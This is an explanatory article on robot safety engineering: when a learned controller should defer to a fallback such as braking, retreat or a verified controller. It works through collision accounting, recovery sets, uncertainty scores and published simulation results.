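# Deferring to a Fallback When a Learned Robot Controller Is Unsure

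## What it means for a robot to defer, and when that reduces harm

Deferral means handing control from a learned controller to a more trusted *fallback* when the learned controller is likely to be wrong. A *learned controller* is a system trained from data to turn camera images and other sensor readings into actions. Nobody has fully verified its behaviour. Engineers use learned controllers because they cope with scenes that hand-written rules handle badly, and add deferral because no test programme covers every scene. The fallback can be a stop, a retreat, a simpler controller, a stronger policy (any rule that maps what the robot senses to what it does) or a person.

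Since May 2023, 24 delivery robots called Potaro have carried medicines and specimens around Toyota Memorial Hospital in Japan. By January 2026 they had covered 27,000 km, with a transport success rate of 99%, according to Toyota's *Coexistence With the In-Hospital Transport Robot Potaro*. When a person or object was in the way, their earlier navigation software always made them slow down, stop, and after a while compute a new route. A Toyota engineer describes this as very safe but inefficient among patients, who did not know how the robot would move. Stopping also caused problems in narrow corridors. A robot and a bed need about 2.3 m to pass comfortably, and Toyota's *Robots Carrying Medicine in Place of Humans!* describes a corridor of about 2.1 m where a halted robot blocked the beds. Ceiling cameras now check such corridors before a robot enters.

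Toyota does not describe a confidence score on Potaro, so suppose a similar robot that has one. As it reaches a corridor, its learned controller proposes to drive on and gives a probability of 0.93 that this is the right action. Subtracting that from one gives a *score* of 0.07, where a higher score means less trust. The engineers have set the *threshold*, the score above which the robot defers, at 0.10. The *gate* is the rule that decides at each step whether the learned controller or the fallback acts. Because 0.07 is below the threshold, the gate lets the learned controller drive on. Two seconds later, the foot of a bed appears in a doorway. The probability drops to 0.71 and the score rises to 0.29, so the fallback takes over and brakes. Gaus, Charaja and Haeufle (2026), in *Confidence-Gated Robot Autonomy*, write the rule as follows: act if u(x) ≤ τ, otherwise defer, where u(x) is the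 score for the input x and τ is the threshold.

An *episode* is one delivery from start to finish, and it contains many such decisions. *Coverage* is the share of decisions, or of time, in which the learned controller acts. *Executed risk* is the error rate among the decisions that the gate let it carry out. A lower threshold normally reduces both. A *false alarm* is a deferral in a case where the learned controller would have succeeded. The braking was a false alarm if a porter was only parking the bed and the robot could have driven past without trouble. In *calibration*, engineers use recorded data to set the threshold so that the gate meets a chosen error rate. *Distribution shift* is any difference between the conditions of training or calibration and those of use, such as a new ward with unfamiliar beds.

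The last term depends on the fallback as well as on the robot's position. A state is *recoverable* for a given fallback if that fallback can still keep the robot safe from there. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a car two feet from a wall at 100 miles per hour, which has not hit anything yet but cannot brake in time. A corridor robot braking from speed v at deceleration a travels v²/2a before it stops. The simulated hospital robot in *Policy Library CBF* (Kim, Okamoto and colleagues, 2026) has limits of 2.85 m/s and 1.7 m/s², so it needs about 2.4 m to stop from full speed. If a bed is 2 m ahead at that speed, it is too late to brake, but a swerve might still work if there is room.

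Kim and colleagues also distinguish a "fallback policy" from a "backup policy", which people often conflate because both are fallbacks in the ordinary sense. A fallback policy is any candidate manoeuvre whose predicted path stays clear for a few seconds, with no guarantee about what happens afterwards. A backup policy must also bring the robot into a known set of states where it can stay safe indefinitely.

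### Two origins: the reject option and the Simplex architecture

The score and the threshold come from pattern recognition. A classifier that must name a class for every input makes many of its mistakes on inputs that fit two classes about equally well. In 1957, C. K. Chow began working on classifiers that may decline to answer. His *On optimum recognition error and reject tradeoff* (1970) gave the best rule for declining and a general relation between the error rate and the reject rate.

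Chow's rule comes from comparing the expected loss of answering with that of refusing. A wrong answer has a loss of 1, and a refusal has a loss of c. If the classifier's best guess is right with probability p, answering has an expected loss of 1 − p, so the classifier should refuse whenever 1 − p is greater than c. Here 1 − p is the score and c is the threshold, so the corridor robot above was following Chow's rule with c = 0.10.

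Chow expressed "unsure" as a number and made explicit the trade-off between fewer errors and more refusals. His rule assumes that p is correct. *Multiple Reject Thresholds* reports that when the estimated probabilities contain errors, the rule no longer gives the best trade-off. The rule also assumes that p reflects every reason a classifier might be unsure. *Machine Learning with a Reject Option* (Hendrickx, Perini and colleagues, 2021) distinguishes ambiguity rejection from novelty rejection. An input is ambiguous when the right label is unclear even though the input resembles the training data. It is novel, according to *Classification with Reject Option* (2025), when there was little or no training data nearby. A bed half out of a doorway may be ambiguous. A type of stretcher that was absent from the controller's training data is novel, and p will not necessarily fall when one appears.

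The other assumption is that every refusal carries the same penalty c. *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert* (2020) notes this assumption across the whole line of work. It may be adequate for a classifier that sorts documents, but a moving robot that declines to act is still moving, so the penalty for declining depends on what happens next.

Sha, Rajkumar and Gagliardi (1995) described the Simplex architecture in *A Software Architecture for Dependable and Evolvable Industrial Computing Systems*. They first built it so that operators could upgrade running control and radar systems, even if the new software had faults. Lui Sha gave the general principle in a 2001 article, *Using Simplicity to Control Complexity*. The technique combines two algorithms so that, as Crenshaw (2008) writes in *Architecture Reference Models for Early Safety Analysis*, the system "retains the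 safety of the first while gaining the features of the second".

Sha works through the standard illustration, sorting a list, in *Integrate Mixed-Criticality Components with Formalized Architectural Patterns*. Suppose engineers have verified a slow sorting program but cannot verify a fast one. They run the fast one inside a wrapper that lets it rearrange items but not add, change or delete them. A quick pass then checks that the output is in order. If the fast program finishes late or gets the order wrong, the slow one sorts the list. The system therefore sorts correctly, and at a guaranteed minimum speed, whatever the fast program does.

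A steering command can't be checked directly, as a sorted list can, so Simplex checks the state that the command would lead to. It rejects the command if that state might lie outside the region where the simple controller can keep the system stable. Sha gives the real example of the Boeing 777, which has a complex, new controller for normal flight and a secondary controller that uses control laws from the Boeing 747, in service for more than 25 years. The aircraft should stay within the limits that the secondary controller can handle.

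Simplex contributed a trusted fallback and a reason to trust it. The safety argument depends on parts simple enough to verify, so the complex part can be anything, including a human. Hobbs and colleagues describe a case from May 2016 in which an F-16 student pilot lost consciousness in a hard turn over Arizona, and an automatic system of this kind rolled the aircraft level and pulled it up less than 3,000 feet above the ground.

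For Simplex, Sha and colleagues assume that the machine's state is observable. A robot that locates beds with a trained network may get that state wrong, and a check on the wrong state is of little use. Chow's approach helps here. Crenshaw's thesis combines the two on a testbed of model cars at the University of Illinois, where the vision system outputs a confidence level for each car's location and the cars stop when their locations are too uncertain.

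### The collision accounting

A gate splits the robot's cases into accepted ones, where the learned controller acts, and deferred ones, where the fallback does. The overall rate is the weighted average:

collision rate = coverage × (rate when the learned controller acts) + (1 − coverage) × (rate under the fallback)

Without the gate, the learned controller would handle the deferred cases too. The first term would stay as it is, and the second would contain the rate at which the controller would have collided in those same cases. Subtracting one total from the other leaves:

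reduction in collision rate = (1 − coverage) × (controller's rate on deferred cases − fallback's rate on deferred cases)

Deferral helps only if the fallback does better on the deferred cases than the controller would have done. Coverage affects the size of the benefit or harm, but not whether deferral helps or harms.

Suppose a robot has a coverage of 80%, where a case is one encounter in a corridor, not one control step. Its learned controller collides in 1% of the accepted cases and would collide in 6% of the deferred ones. Without a gate, the learned controller would handle every case and collide in 0.8 × 1% + 0.2 × 6% = 2.0% of them.

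| Arrangement | Executed risk | Overall collision rate | Collisions per 1,000 encounters |
|---|---|---|---|
| No gate | 2.0% | 2.0% | 20 |
| Fallback never collides | 1.0% | 0.8% | 8 |
| Fallback collides in 4% of deferred cases | 1.0% | 1.6% | 16 |
| Fallback collides in 6% of deferred cases | 1.0% | 2.0% | 20 |
| Fallback collides in 8% of deferred cases | 1.0% | 2.4% | 24 |

The fallback in the third row collides twice as often as the ungated robot does on average, yet it prevents a fifth of all collisions because it receives only hard cases. Conversely, a braking routine may have an excellent record over all encounters and still collide in 8% of those the gate sends it, in which case the robot would be safer with no gate. Only testing the fallback on the deferred cases can show whether the gate makes the robot safer. Executed risk is 1.0% in every gated row, so a developer who publishes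 only that figure leaves out how well the fallback performs.

Deferring also reduces the robot's autonomy. In the same example, the gate defers in 200 of 1,000 encounters. The controller would have collided in 12 of those, so the other 188 are false alarms. The fallback, with its 4% collision rate, collides in 8, so the gate defers 50 times for each collision it avoids. Whether that is worthwhile depends on how much is lost with each deferral, and readers need both the deferral rate and the collision rate to judge it. *Calibrated Predictive Safety for Heterogeneous Robots* (2026) says designers should report the two together, because a system that is safe only by stopping constantly is of no use.

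Madras, Pitassi and Zemel (2017) do a similar calculation for machine learning in *Predict Responsibly*. They replace Chow's constant c with the actual loss of whoever decides when the model defers, and prove that the reject option is the special case in which that loss is constant. In their example, a model is bad at spotting melanomas without pigment, and its uncertainty estimates reflect this. It should still answer if the doctor is even worse at spotting them. The formula that Gaus and colleagues offer for setting a threshold instead assigns a fixed penalty to each deferral and leaves out failures of the fallback.

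Gaus and colleagues do vary the fallback, however, in a simple simulation of a robot passing through a narrow opening. Collisions rose substantially when they replaced a fallback that waits safely with one that drives straight on. *Runtime Safety Filtering for Two-Terminal Hazards in Robotic Battery Recycling* (2026) reports benchmark runs in which the hazard rate was 0.269 with no filter. Retreating on an alarm cut that rate by about 0.20 under each of three alarm rules. Under one of those rules, a fallback that searches among sampled alternative actions had a hazard rate 0.328 higher than retreat did, which is worse than having no filter, as in the bottom row of the table.

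Two of the quantities in the table are harder to estimate than they appear. Once the robot has braked, nobody sees what the controller would have done, so the 6% has to come from simulation or some other indirect estimate. The fallback's rate may also depend on coverage, because human operators tire. *Fatigue-Aware Learning to Defer via Constrained Optimisation* (Zhang, Rosewarne and Nguyen, 2026) models a human expert whose accuracy changes with accumulated workload. If a threshold sends twice as many cases to a remote operator, that operator's answers may get worse.

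### Four conditions for a safety claim

The score has to identify the dangerous cases. If the score in the example were pure noise, accepted and deferred cases would both carry the average risk of 2.0%. A fallback that collides in 4% of the cases it receives would then raise the overall collision rate to 2.4%, whereas with a good score it lowered the rate to 1.6%. A score can also be worse than noise. Gaus and colleagues tested a classifier on recordings from head-worn cameras and found that it was, on average, more confident about activities missing from its training than about those it had learned. *Rethinking Safety for Generalist Robots* (2026) questions whether uncertainty alone will capture every safety-critical situation, and warns that compensating by deferring very often can overwhelm the people on call.

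The alarm also has to come while recovery is still possible. *RESCUE* (Ahmedt-Aristizabal, Khamis and colleagues, 2026) points out, from simulated manipulation, that an accurate alarm may come too late to be useful. Making the gate more sensitive triggers the hand-off earlier. In *Continue, Abort, or Fall* (2026), a study of humanoid robots doing acrobatics, an earlier hand-off gives the abort manoeuvre more time to recover but also interrupts more manoeuvres that would have succeeded.

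The fallback must also keep the robot safe when started from the state in which it takes over, in the robot's actual surroundings. In the simulated hospital of Kim and colleagues, stretchers fill the usable width of a corridor and travel at 3.0 m/s, slightly faster than the robot's top speed. A robot that can only brake would stay in their path, even with a perfect uncertainty score and a perfectly timed alarm. A robot that backs away along the corridor gets caught, but one that enters a side room and waits there avoids the stretchers.

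Finally, all of this must remain true when the robot is in use. Hobbs and colleagues note that when a real machine deviates significantly from its model, guarantees derived from the model are invalid. The same applies to collision rates measured before the corridors changed. Suppose the hospital refits a ward, and the controller's collision rate on accepted cases rises from 1% to 3% without any change in the scores. With the fallback's rate still at 4%, the overall rate doubles from 1.6% to 3.2%. Coverage stays at 80%, so the robot defers as often as before, and a log of its deferrals would not show the increase in collisions.

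## Choosing a fallback that is safe where it will be used

Stopping is the simplest fallback for a robot on wheels. Engineers can calculate the stopping distance from its speed and brakes, and a robot stopped on a level floor needs no camera to stay where it is. But people and vehicles can still run into a stopped robot, and some machines cannot rest safely with their motors off.

Cutting the power to a legged robot could make it fall, so its emergency stop has to do more than that. A committee draft from ISO, the international standards body, says industrial robots that balance by active control "could become unstable in the absence of power". MIT Technology Review reports that an IEEE study group on standards for humanoid robots regards tipping over as the main safety problem. In the manual for a legged robot from Rainbow Robotics, the emergency button puts all the joints into a high-damping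 mode, in which they resist outside forces but accept no commands. The manual tells users to allow up to about 1 m for a safety stop on flat ground, and more on slopes.

A flying drone has no fallback equivalent to parking a car. It falls if its motors stop, and it needs an estimate of its position to hover in place.

Whether braking is a safe fallback also depends on grip. In a simulated test by Kim and colleagues, a car drives at 10 m/s towards one or two obstacles on a patch of black ice. The friction coefficient drops from 1.0 to 0.25, and the controller has no information about the drop until the car reaches the ice. On the ice, a car braking on all four wheels needs about 20 m to stop instead of about 5 m. Full braking was a valid fallback on the dry road, but on the ice, four safety methods that had braking as their only fallback failed in 62% to 78% of 100 trials. A trial counted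 as a failure if the car collided or the method at any point found no permissible command. Using a lane change as the fallback instead reduced failures to between 14% and 35% for two of the methods and made little difference for the other two.

Retreat takes the robot away from the hazard, often over ground it has just crossed without trouble. It fails if something is following the robot or has blocked the way back. Replanning looks for another action that still serves the task, so it interrupts the work least, but it may rely on the same faulty estimate of the surroundings that set off the alarm. A verified simple controller, as in the Simplex architecture, comes with a proof, but the proof holds only for the states and conditions the engineers analysed. A learned recovery policy can cope with situations too complicated for hand-written rules, but like the learned controller it takes over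 from, it has not been fully verified.

### Recovery sets and the sensors that remain

Whatever the fallback does first, it has to end somewhere the robot can stay. Sinha, Schmerling and Pavone (2023), in *Closing the Loop on Runtime Monitors with Fallback-Safe MPC*, define a *recovery set* as a set of safe states in which a given recovery policy can keep the robot indefinitely, using only the sensors that still work. In symbols:

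f(x, π(g(x)), w) ∈ R for every state x in R and every disturbance w in W

Here R is the recovery set, and g(x) is what the remaining sensors measure when the true state is x. The recovery policy π turns that measurement into a command. W is the range of disturbances, such as wind, that the designers allow for, and f gives the next state. Every step that starts inside the set therefore ends inside it. A state outside the recovery set is also recoverable if the fallback can bring the robot from there into the set without an accident.

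The condition about sensors exists because an alarm often means that a camera, or the network that interprets its images, has become unreliable. In simulations by Sinha and colleagues, a drone can still determine its tilt and speed after its vision fails, but not its position, so it cannot reliably avoid walls. It doesn't need its position once it has landed, so the landed states form a recovery set, and the recovery policy is to do nothing. The right set also depends on the task. If vision fails during a landing, the recovery policy is to climb into open space, and the recovery set is the states in which the drone is high enough to do so.

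In another simulation, the drone has to cross a road to reach a point in the air. If its vision fails, it must land on one side of the road or the other, but not on the road itself. The recovery set therefore has two separate parts, and a drone crossing at normal speed may be unable to reach either when the alarm goes off.

Sinha and colleagues solve this with model predictive control, in which the controller plans a short way ahead, carries out the first command and then plans again. At each step their controller makes two plans, one for the task and a fallback that ends in the recovery set for any wind within the assumed limits. Both plans must begin with the same command, so if the alarm comes at the next step, the drone follows the rest of the fallback plan, which it made while its vision was still working. The drone also switches to the fallback if the controller cannot find a valid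 pair of plans.

This controller always kept a landing on the near side available as the drone approached the road. The drone slowed down and crossed only after finding a plan that would end on the far side. A comparison controller flew normally and looked for a landing only after vision had failed, using the last good position. By then the drone had no safe landing left and came down on the road.

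The drone slows down on every crossing to keep the fallback available, even when no alarm comes. Coverage does not reflect this slowdown, because the normal controller is in charge throughout. Designers can let the drone fly less cautiously by accepting only small position errors as normal, but it then defers more often. The evidence is a few illustrative flights of a simulated two-dimensional drone with a perfect alarm, so it gives no failure rate. Sinha and colleagues test a calibrated alarm separately, on a simulated aircraft.

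### Learning the way back

An engineer can specify where a drone may land much more easily than the states from which an arm will succeed in picking one sweet out of a cluttered workspace. Ahmed and Begum (2026), in *TAIL-Safe*, learned such a set of states from examples. They built a three-dimensional replica of the workspace from 100 photographs and ran about 500 disturbed attempts at each of two tasks in it. About 40% of the attempts failed. They used these attempts to train a function Q(s, a), which estimates the lowest score the robot will later reach if it takes action a in state s. The score combines whether the target is in view, whether it resembles the training images, and how well the gripper is placed to grasp it. When Q is negative, the recovery controller changes the proposed action in up to ten small steps, each in the direction that raises Q fastest.

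On a real arm, with objects displaced by up to 5 cm and turned by up to 30°, the original policy succeeded in 20% to 25% of runs. With the recovery controller, it succeeded in all 50 runs of each task. The improvement is large, although the lower figures must be approximate, since 25% of 50 is not a whole number. Even with no failures in 50 runs, the true failure rate could be as high as about 6%.

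Ahmed and Begum also tried a learned barrier function, another kind of safety score. It separated safe from unsafe states almost perfectly, but it was nearly flat across the unsafe region, so following its slope led back to safety in only 6.9% of cases. A score that detects unsafe states very well can therefore be useless for choosing the robot's next action.

TAIL-Safe has no formal guarantee, and its predictions become unreliable when objects are displaced further than in training. It also uses visual features from the policy it supervises, so a vision failure could disable the policy and its fallback together, which is the situation the sensor condition in a recovery set rules out.

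### Four fallbacks compared on the same task

*Runtime Safety Filtering for Two-Terminal Hazards in Robotic Battery Recycling* changes the fallback while keeping the controller and the alarm the same. The learned controller is OpenVLA, which turns camera images and a written instruction into arm movements. It runs with frozen weights in LIBERO, a set of simulated tabletop tasks. The arm carries a grocery item, which stands in for a piece of metal, past a battery module with two exposed terminals. Coming close to one terminal is harmless, but a conductor across both would short-circuit the cell. The simulation has no electrical model, so an episode counts as hazardous if the item comes within 20 mm of both terminals at once.

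With the terminals at bench height, the arm carried the item over them and never came within 20 mm of both. For the main comparison, the terminals are therefore placed directly on its route, 50 mm apart and raised to the height at which the arm carries the item.

The gate in this study reads a predicted distance, not the controller's uncertainty. It looks three control steps ahead and rejects a movement that would bring the item too close. Under the "both" rule, too close means within 20 mm of both terminals, and under the "either" rule it means within 10 mm of either one. The "combined" rule rejects a movement that would come within 20 mm of both or 5 mm of either. After a rejection, one of four fallbacks acts:

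- Holding cancels the commanded movement.
- Retreat moves the item in the permitted direction that gains the most clearance.
- Barrier projection makes a small change to the command, so that the arm uses up only part of the remaining clearance. It holds if it finds no such change, which happened in 9% of interventions.
- Sampled search goes through a list of alternatives, starting with those closest to the original command, and takes the first that the rule permits.

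Each comparison uses 192 episodes with matched starting conditions.

| Alarm rule | Fallback | Task success | Hazard rate | Movements rejected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | None | 0.448 | 0.269 | – |
| Both | Holding | 0.146 | 0.036 | 20.6% |
| Both | Retreat | 0.427 | 0.016 | 2.0% |
| Both | Barrier projection | 0.469 | 0.141 | 1.7% |
| Both | Sampled search | 0.500 | 0.219 | 3.5% |
| Either | Holding | 0.146 | 0.047 | 21.2% |
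| Either | Retreat | 0.443 | 0.016 | 1.7% |
| Either | Barrier projection | 0.453 | 0.156 | 1.6% |
| Either | Sampled search | 0.516 | 0.359 | 4.0% |
| Combined | Holding | 0.137 | 0.039 | 22.0% |
| Combined | Retreat | 0.438 | 0.021 | 1.8% |
| Combined | Barrier projection | 0.438 | 0.109 | 1.9% |
| Combined | Sampled search | 0.391 | 0.164 | 3.4% |

Holding reduced task success by 0.281 to 0.302 compared with retreat, with no measurable gain in safety. Under the "both" rule, seven episodes were hazardous with holding and three with retreat. (The study's text puts retreat's reduction in hazard at about 0.20, somewhat less than the 0.25 that the table implies.)

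The last column suggests why holding did so badly. When the arm stops in front of the terminals, the scene stays much the same, so the controller probably proposes much the same movement and the gate rejects it again. With the same rule and threshold, coverage was about 98% with retreat and about 79% with holding, so how much autonomy a robot loses depends on the fallback as well as the gate.

Barrier projection and sampled search left more hazard than retreat did under every rule, and their task success was not significantly higher. Both stay close to the original command, so they can keep the item near the limit, which is itself the hazard. When barrier projection could use up 90% of the remaining clearance at each step instead of 50%, its hazard rate under the combined rule rose from 0.109 to 0.177.

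The comparison may be somewhat unfair to these two fallbacks because all the fallbacks share margins that work well with retreat, and one that stays near the limit may need a wider margin. According to the study, alarm rules should not be compared at one shared margin. At 5 mm, the "both" rule had a hazard rate of 0.312 and the "either" rule 0.080, yet each rule reached 0.016 with a suitable margin. In a further test of the fallbacks, with randomly placed modules, the combined rule used wider margins of 30 mm and 10 mm. Sampled search had a hazard rate of 0.026, compared with 0.115 with no filter and 0.005 with retreat. Its task success was 0.745, slightly above retreat's 0.703 and well above holding's 0.542.

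A test of a second OpenVLA policy, which carried a bowl, confirmed part of the result. Under the "either" rule, retreat reduced the hazard rate from 0.094 to 0.062, while the other three fallbacks left it at 0.094. But holding and retreat had the same task success, 0.562, so the large drop in task success from holding did not recur. Even with holding, the gate rejected only 3.7% of movements in this test, so less task progress could be lost.

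The filter in all these tests received exact distances from the simulator. A real robot would have to estimate them, so the study also added random errors to the distances. Each error stayed fixed for a whole episode, and hazards were still counted from the true positions. Retreat was the fallback throughout, and the error sizes below are standard deviations.

| Error in the filter's distances | Hazard, "either" rule | Success, "either" rule | Hazard, combined rule | Success, combined rule |
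|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.016 | 0.443 | 0.021 | 0.438 |
| Terminal positions, 5 mm | 0.036 | 0.458 | 0.036 | 0.432 |
| Terminal positions, 10 mm | 0.073 | 0.427 | 0.078 | 0.432 |
| Terminal positions, 20 mm | 0.094 | 0.375 | 0.083 | 0.396 |
| Size of the carried item, 10 mm | 0.120 | 0.411 | 0.089 | 0.411 |

Even with 20 mm errors in the terminal positions, the filter kept the hazard rate far below the unfiltered policy's 0.269. Underestimating the carried item's size by 10 mm was worse because it makes every distance wrong in the dangerous direction, whereas errors in the two terminal positions are independent and can partly offset each other. Under the "either" rule, the size error reduced the share of movements the gate rejected from 1.7% to 1.5% and raised the hazard rate more than sevenfold.

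### When holding means repeating an old command

In the battery tests, holding stops the arm, but in other systems it means repeating the last accepted command, which can become more wrong with every step. Ahmari, Hemmati and colleagues (2026) studied this in *Confidence-Gated Vision-Only Heading Alignment for UAV–UGV Cooperative Systems*, using a camera-based predictor of the relative heading between a drone and a ground vehicle. Their gate accepts a prediction only if the vehicle looks large enough in the image and recent predictions agree. They tested it on laboratory recordings to which they added artificial noise.

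At the highest level of noise in the vehicle's apparent position, the gate accepted only 1.6% of predictions. These had a mean error of 0.44°, compared with 0.75° for all predictions without the gate. But the vehicle needs a command at every step, so the fallback repeated the last accepted one whenever the gate rejected a prediction. The resulting commands were very smooth because they hardly changed, but their mean error over the whole recording was 3.22°, more than four times the error without the gate. Judging the gate by its accepted predictions alone would make it look like an improvement.

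Ahmari and colleagues then replaced the frozen command with a gradual update, in which each new command is a weighted average of the previous command and the latest prediction:

new command = (1 − α) × previous command + α × latest prediction

With the same gate decisions, the mean error fell to 0.50°. Gradual updating works here because the added noise is random at each step and averages out. It still relies on the predictor that the gate has just rejected, so it would not correct a steady bias. Even with gradual updating, the gate sometimes increased the error. With noise in the vehicle's apparent size, the mean error was 0.228° without a gate, 0.350° with frozen commands and 0.248° with gradual updating. With no added noise, the figures were 0.094°, 0.102° and 0.100°. Because these tests used recordings, the commands never affected what the camera recorded next, and the errors might grow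 or shrink differently in flight.

### Choosing among several fallbacks

In Kim and colleagues' simulated hospital, retreating from the faster stretchers is little better than stopping. The robot needs about 3.4 seconds at its maximum acceleration to go from full speed forwards to full speed backwards, and an oncoming stretcher covers about 10 m in that time. Even after that, the stretcher keeps gaining on the robot.

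Kim and colleagues ran 100 cases, each with 50 moving people and two or three stretchers. They gave four safety methods a single fallback, retracing the robot's path. The best of these methods reached the goal in 14% of cases. Their own method predicts the outcome of many manoeuvres over the next 7.2 seconds. The manoeuvres include stopping, reversing, moving off in any of 12 directions and entering a nearby room. This method succeeded in 86% of cases, ended in a collision or with no permissible command in 12%, and ran out of time in 2%.

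The method also had to choose the right manoeuvre from the list. A variant with the same manoeuvres, including the side rooms, succeeded in 1% of cases. It always chose the option that changed the robot's intended movement least. Kim and colleagues suggest this kept the robot on its route until it had too little time or space to turn off. The successful version chooses the manoeuvre that leaves the widest range of permissible commands. Small corrections also did badly in the battery tests, but on the icy road, another method that chose the smallest change had no failures in 100 trials.

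A single fallback is sometimes enough. When Kim and colleagues simulated a drone among 48 moving obstacles, one method with a single retreat manoeuvre succeeded in 99 of 100 trials, while the method with a library of manoeuvres succeeded in all 100. The extra manoeuvres mattered in the corridor because the only good way out depended on where the nearest door was. All of these rates come from simulations in which conventional controllers did the normal driving and flying. Kim and colleagues also ran their method on a real rover among three pedestrians and on a real drone, but motion-capture cameras supplied the positions.

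*Calibrated Predictive Safety for Heterogeneous Robots* puts its fallbacks in a fixed order. If none of the proposed actions passes the safety checks, the robot brakes. Next it tries reversing to the last state where it had a permissible action, then searching again with more candidates and a shorter planning horizon. Finally, it asks a person to take over by remote control.

This order assumes that the robot can brake safely from every state in which it operates. Engineers are to verify this in advance for each type of robot, and the safety checks reject any action after which the robot could no longer brake safely. As with the drone at the road, the normal controller has to give up some actions to keep the fallback available. If the assumption holds, braking always keeps the robot safe, and the later steps mainly get the task moving again. The assumption would not hold in the hospital corridor,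 where each second the robot waited before trying the next step would bring the stretchers 3 m closer. The paper excludes from its guarantee cases where a person moves into the robot's path after the check or a load changes the stopping distance.

Its tests use simulated manipulation tasks, where stopping is rarely dangerous. Adding the safety checks and fallbacks to the basic policy reduced collisions from 18% to 4% of episodes, but increased the share of episodes in which the robot got stuck from 12% to 17%. Also adding a learned model to rank the permitted actions lowered these rates to 3% and 9%. The results give only an overall rate for the fallbacks, 8% for the full system, so they do not show how often braking was enough or how often the robot needed a person. Even when someone is available, they need time to understand the situation, so stopping must be safe in the meantime.

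## Choosing a confidence score and testing whether it finds the errors

Even a good fallback is of little use if the gate does not switch to it, so the gate's score has to be high when the learned controller is about to fail. There are many ways to compute such a score, and the choice depends largely on whether the controller picks from a fixed list of answers, as a classifier does, or generates movements.

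### Scores for classifiers

Most classifiers end in a softmax, a function that turns the network's raw outputs into one probability per class, with the probabilities adding up to 1. Three scores come straight from these probabilities:

- Least confidence is 1 minus the largest probability. This is the score in Chow's rule.
- Margin is the gap between the two largest probabilities. A small gap means doubt, so engineers reverse its sign to get a score that rises as trust falls.
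- Entropy is −Σ p log p, summed over the classes. It is zero when one class has all the probability and highest when every class is equally likely.

With two classes, least confidence, margin and entropy all rank cases in the same order, but with more classes they can disagree. Suppose a network gives three classes the probabilities 0.50, 0.45 and 0.05 for one image, and 0.50, 0.25 and 0.25 for another. Least confidence is 0.50 for both. The first image has the smaller margin (0.05 against 0.25), but the second has the higher entropy (1.04 against 0.86), so margin and entropy disagree about which prediction is less certain.

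Other scores compare several predictions for the same input. Dropout randomly switches off units of the network at each training step. In Monte Carlo dropout, engineers leave it on during use and run each input through the network many times. The score is the entropy of the averaged probabilities or the variance between passes. An ensemble does the same with several networks that started training from different random values. The predictions should differ only where the training data did not determine the answer. Thirty passes take about thirty times the computation of one, and a robot may not have time for that.

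Reconstruction error is computed from the input without using the classifier's answer. It measures how badly an autoencoder, a network that compresses an input into a short code, rebuilds the input from that code. An autoencoder trained only on familiar scenes will usually rebuild unfamiliar ones badly, so a large error suggests that the input is novel. The error is much less useful for detecting ambiguous inputs, which may look familiar.

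### Why the order of the scores matters most

Suppose five cases have scores of 0.02, 0.05, 0.10, 0.30 and 0.60, and the gate has to accept three of them. It defers the last two. Squaring every score keeps them in the same order, so the gate still defers the same two. *What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?* (Rabanser and Papernot, 2025) makes the general point that any rescaling that preserves the order of the scores leaves the accepted cases, and therefore the executed risk, unchanged at a given coverage.

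Engineers put much effort into calibrating probabilities, which is different from calibrating a threshold. A classifier's probabilities are calibrated if, for example, 90% of the predictions it makes with a probability of 0.9 are correct. Chow's rule needs calibrated probabilities because a threshold of 0.10 is meant to be a 10% chance of error. But if engineers choose the threshold from recorded data to reach a certain coverage or error rate, they only need wrong predictions to have higher scores than right ones.

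Temperature scaling, the most common correction, divides the raw outputs by a constant before the softmax. Rabanser and Papernot point out that this can change the ranking of cases, although *Knowing When to Answer* (2026) describes it as preserving the ranking. The two images above tie at a largest probability of 0.50. Dividing their raw outputs by 2 changes this to 0.44 for the first and 0.41 for the second, while dividing by 0.5 gives 0.55 and 0.67, so the order depends on the constant. In practice the effect is small. In Rabanser and Papernot's tests on a standard set of images, temperature scaling made the probabilities much better calibrated but hardly improved the choice of which cases to accept. An ensemble of five networks improved that choice the most, because averaging their predictions changes the ranking. Histogram binning, another correction, can make a gate worse because it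 gives every score within a range the same value, and the gate can no longer tell those cases apart.

### Seven scores on three datasets

Gaus and colleagues directly tested whether scores rank wrong predictions above correct ones, using a classifier that identifies a person's activity from wearable-sensor recordings. They computed seven scores: entropy, margin, least confidence, the closely related variation ratio, two scores from 30 dropout passes, and the entropy of a three-network ensemble. Their main measure was Spearman's rank correlation, ρ, between each score and whether the prediction was wrong. It is zero if the two are unrelated and positive if wrong predictions tend to have higher scores.

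To find how accurate a classifier must be for its scores to be useful, they trained the same network on between 5% and 70% of the training data, three times for each amount. They set the threshold at the lowest accuracy where ρ was reliably above zero in all three runs and varied little between them.

| Dataset | Activities | Test recordings | Accuracy in the main tests | Scores useful above |
|---|---|---|---|---|
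| GTEA | 20 | 1,954 | about 46% | about 33% |
| EGO4D | 7 | 1,875 | about 63.5% | about 58% |
| iAssist | 8 | 6,514 | about 96.5% | about 70% |

There is no universal minimum accuracy, since 46% was enough on GTEA but would have been too low on either of the other two datasets. The figures are approximate because they come from tests with only five amounts of training data. Still, a developer cannot assume that a weak classifier's confidence scores will reveal when it is likely to be wrong.

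Above the minimum, the choice of score made little difference. On EGO4D, ρ ranged from 0.264 to 0.300. With thresholds matched for coverage, each of the other six scores led to the same decision as softmax entropy on whether to act or defer in at least 97.8% of cases. At 80% coverage, two unrelated scores would match by chance in only 68% of cases. The extra computation for the dropout passes and the ensemble therefore brought almost no benefit. This may not hold everywhere, since the larger ensemble in Rabanser and Papernot's image tests did help.

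None of the seven scores was very good at separating errors from correct predictions. AUROC, another measure of ranking, is the chance that a randomly chosen error has a higher score than a randomly chosen correct prediction, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. The seven scores had AUROCs between 0.647 and 0.673 on EGO4D. Accepting only the most confident 10% of predictions reduced the error rate from 36.5% to 19.9%. Moving the threshold had a far larger effect than switching to a different score, both on EGO4D and in the paper's simple navigation simulation.

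These tests evaluated classifiers on recordings, not controllers in a closed loop, where one wrong movement may put the robot in a situation its training did not cover.

### Missing frames and unfamiliar activities

Gaus and colleagues then changed the test data in two ways, first by removing up to half the frames of each recording. With half the frames missing, the rank correlation stayed positive (ρ was 0.302 on EGO4D, 0.368 on iAssist and 0.278 on GTEA). On GTEA, however, the gate did not reduce the error rate, so a positive rank correlation does not guarantee that a particular threshold will reduce errors.

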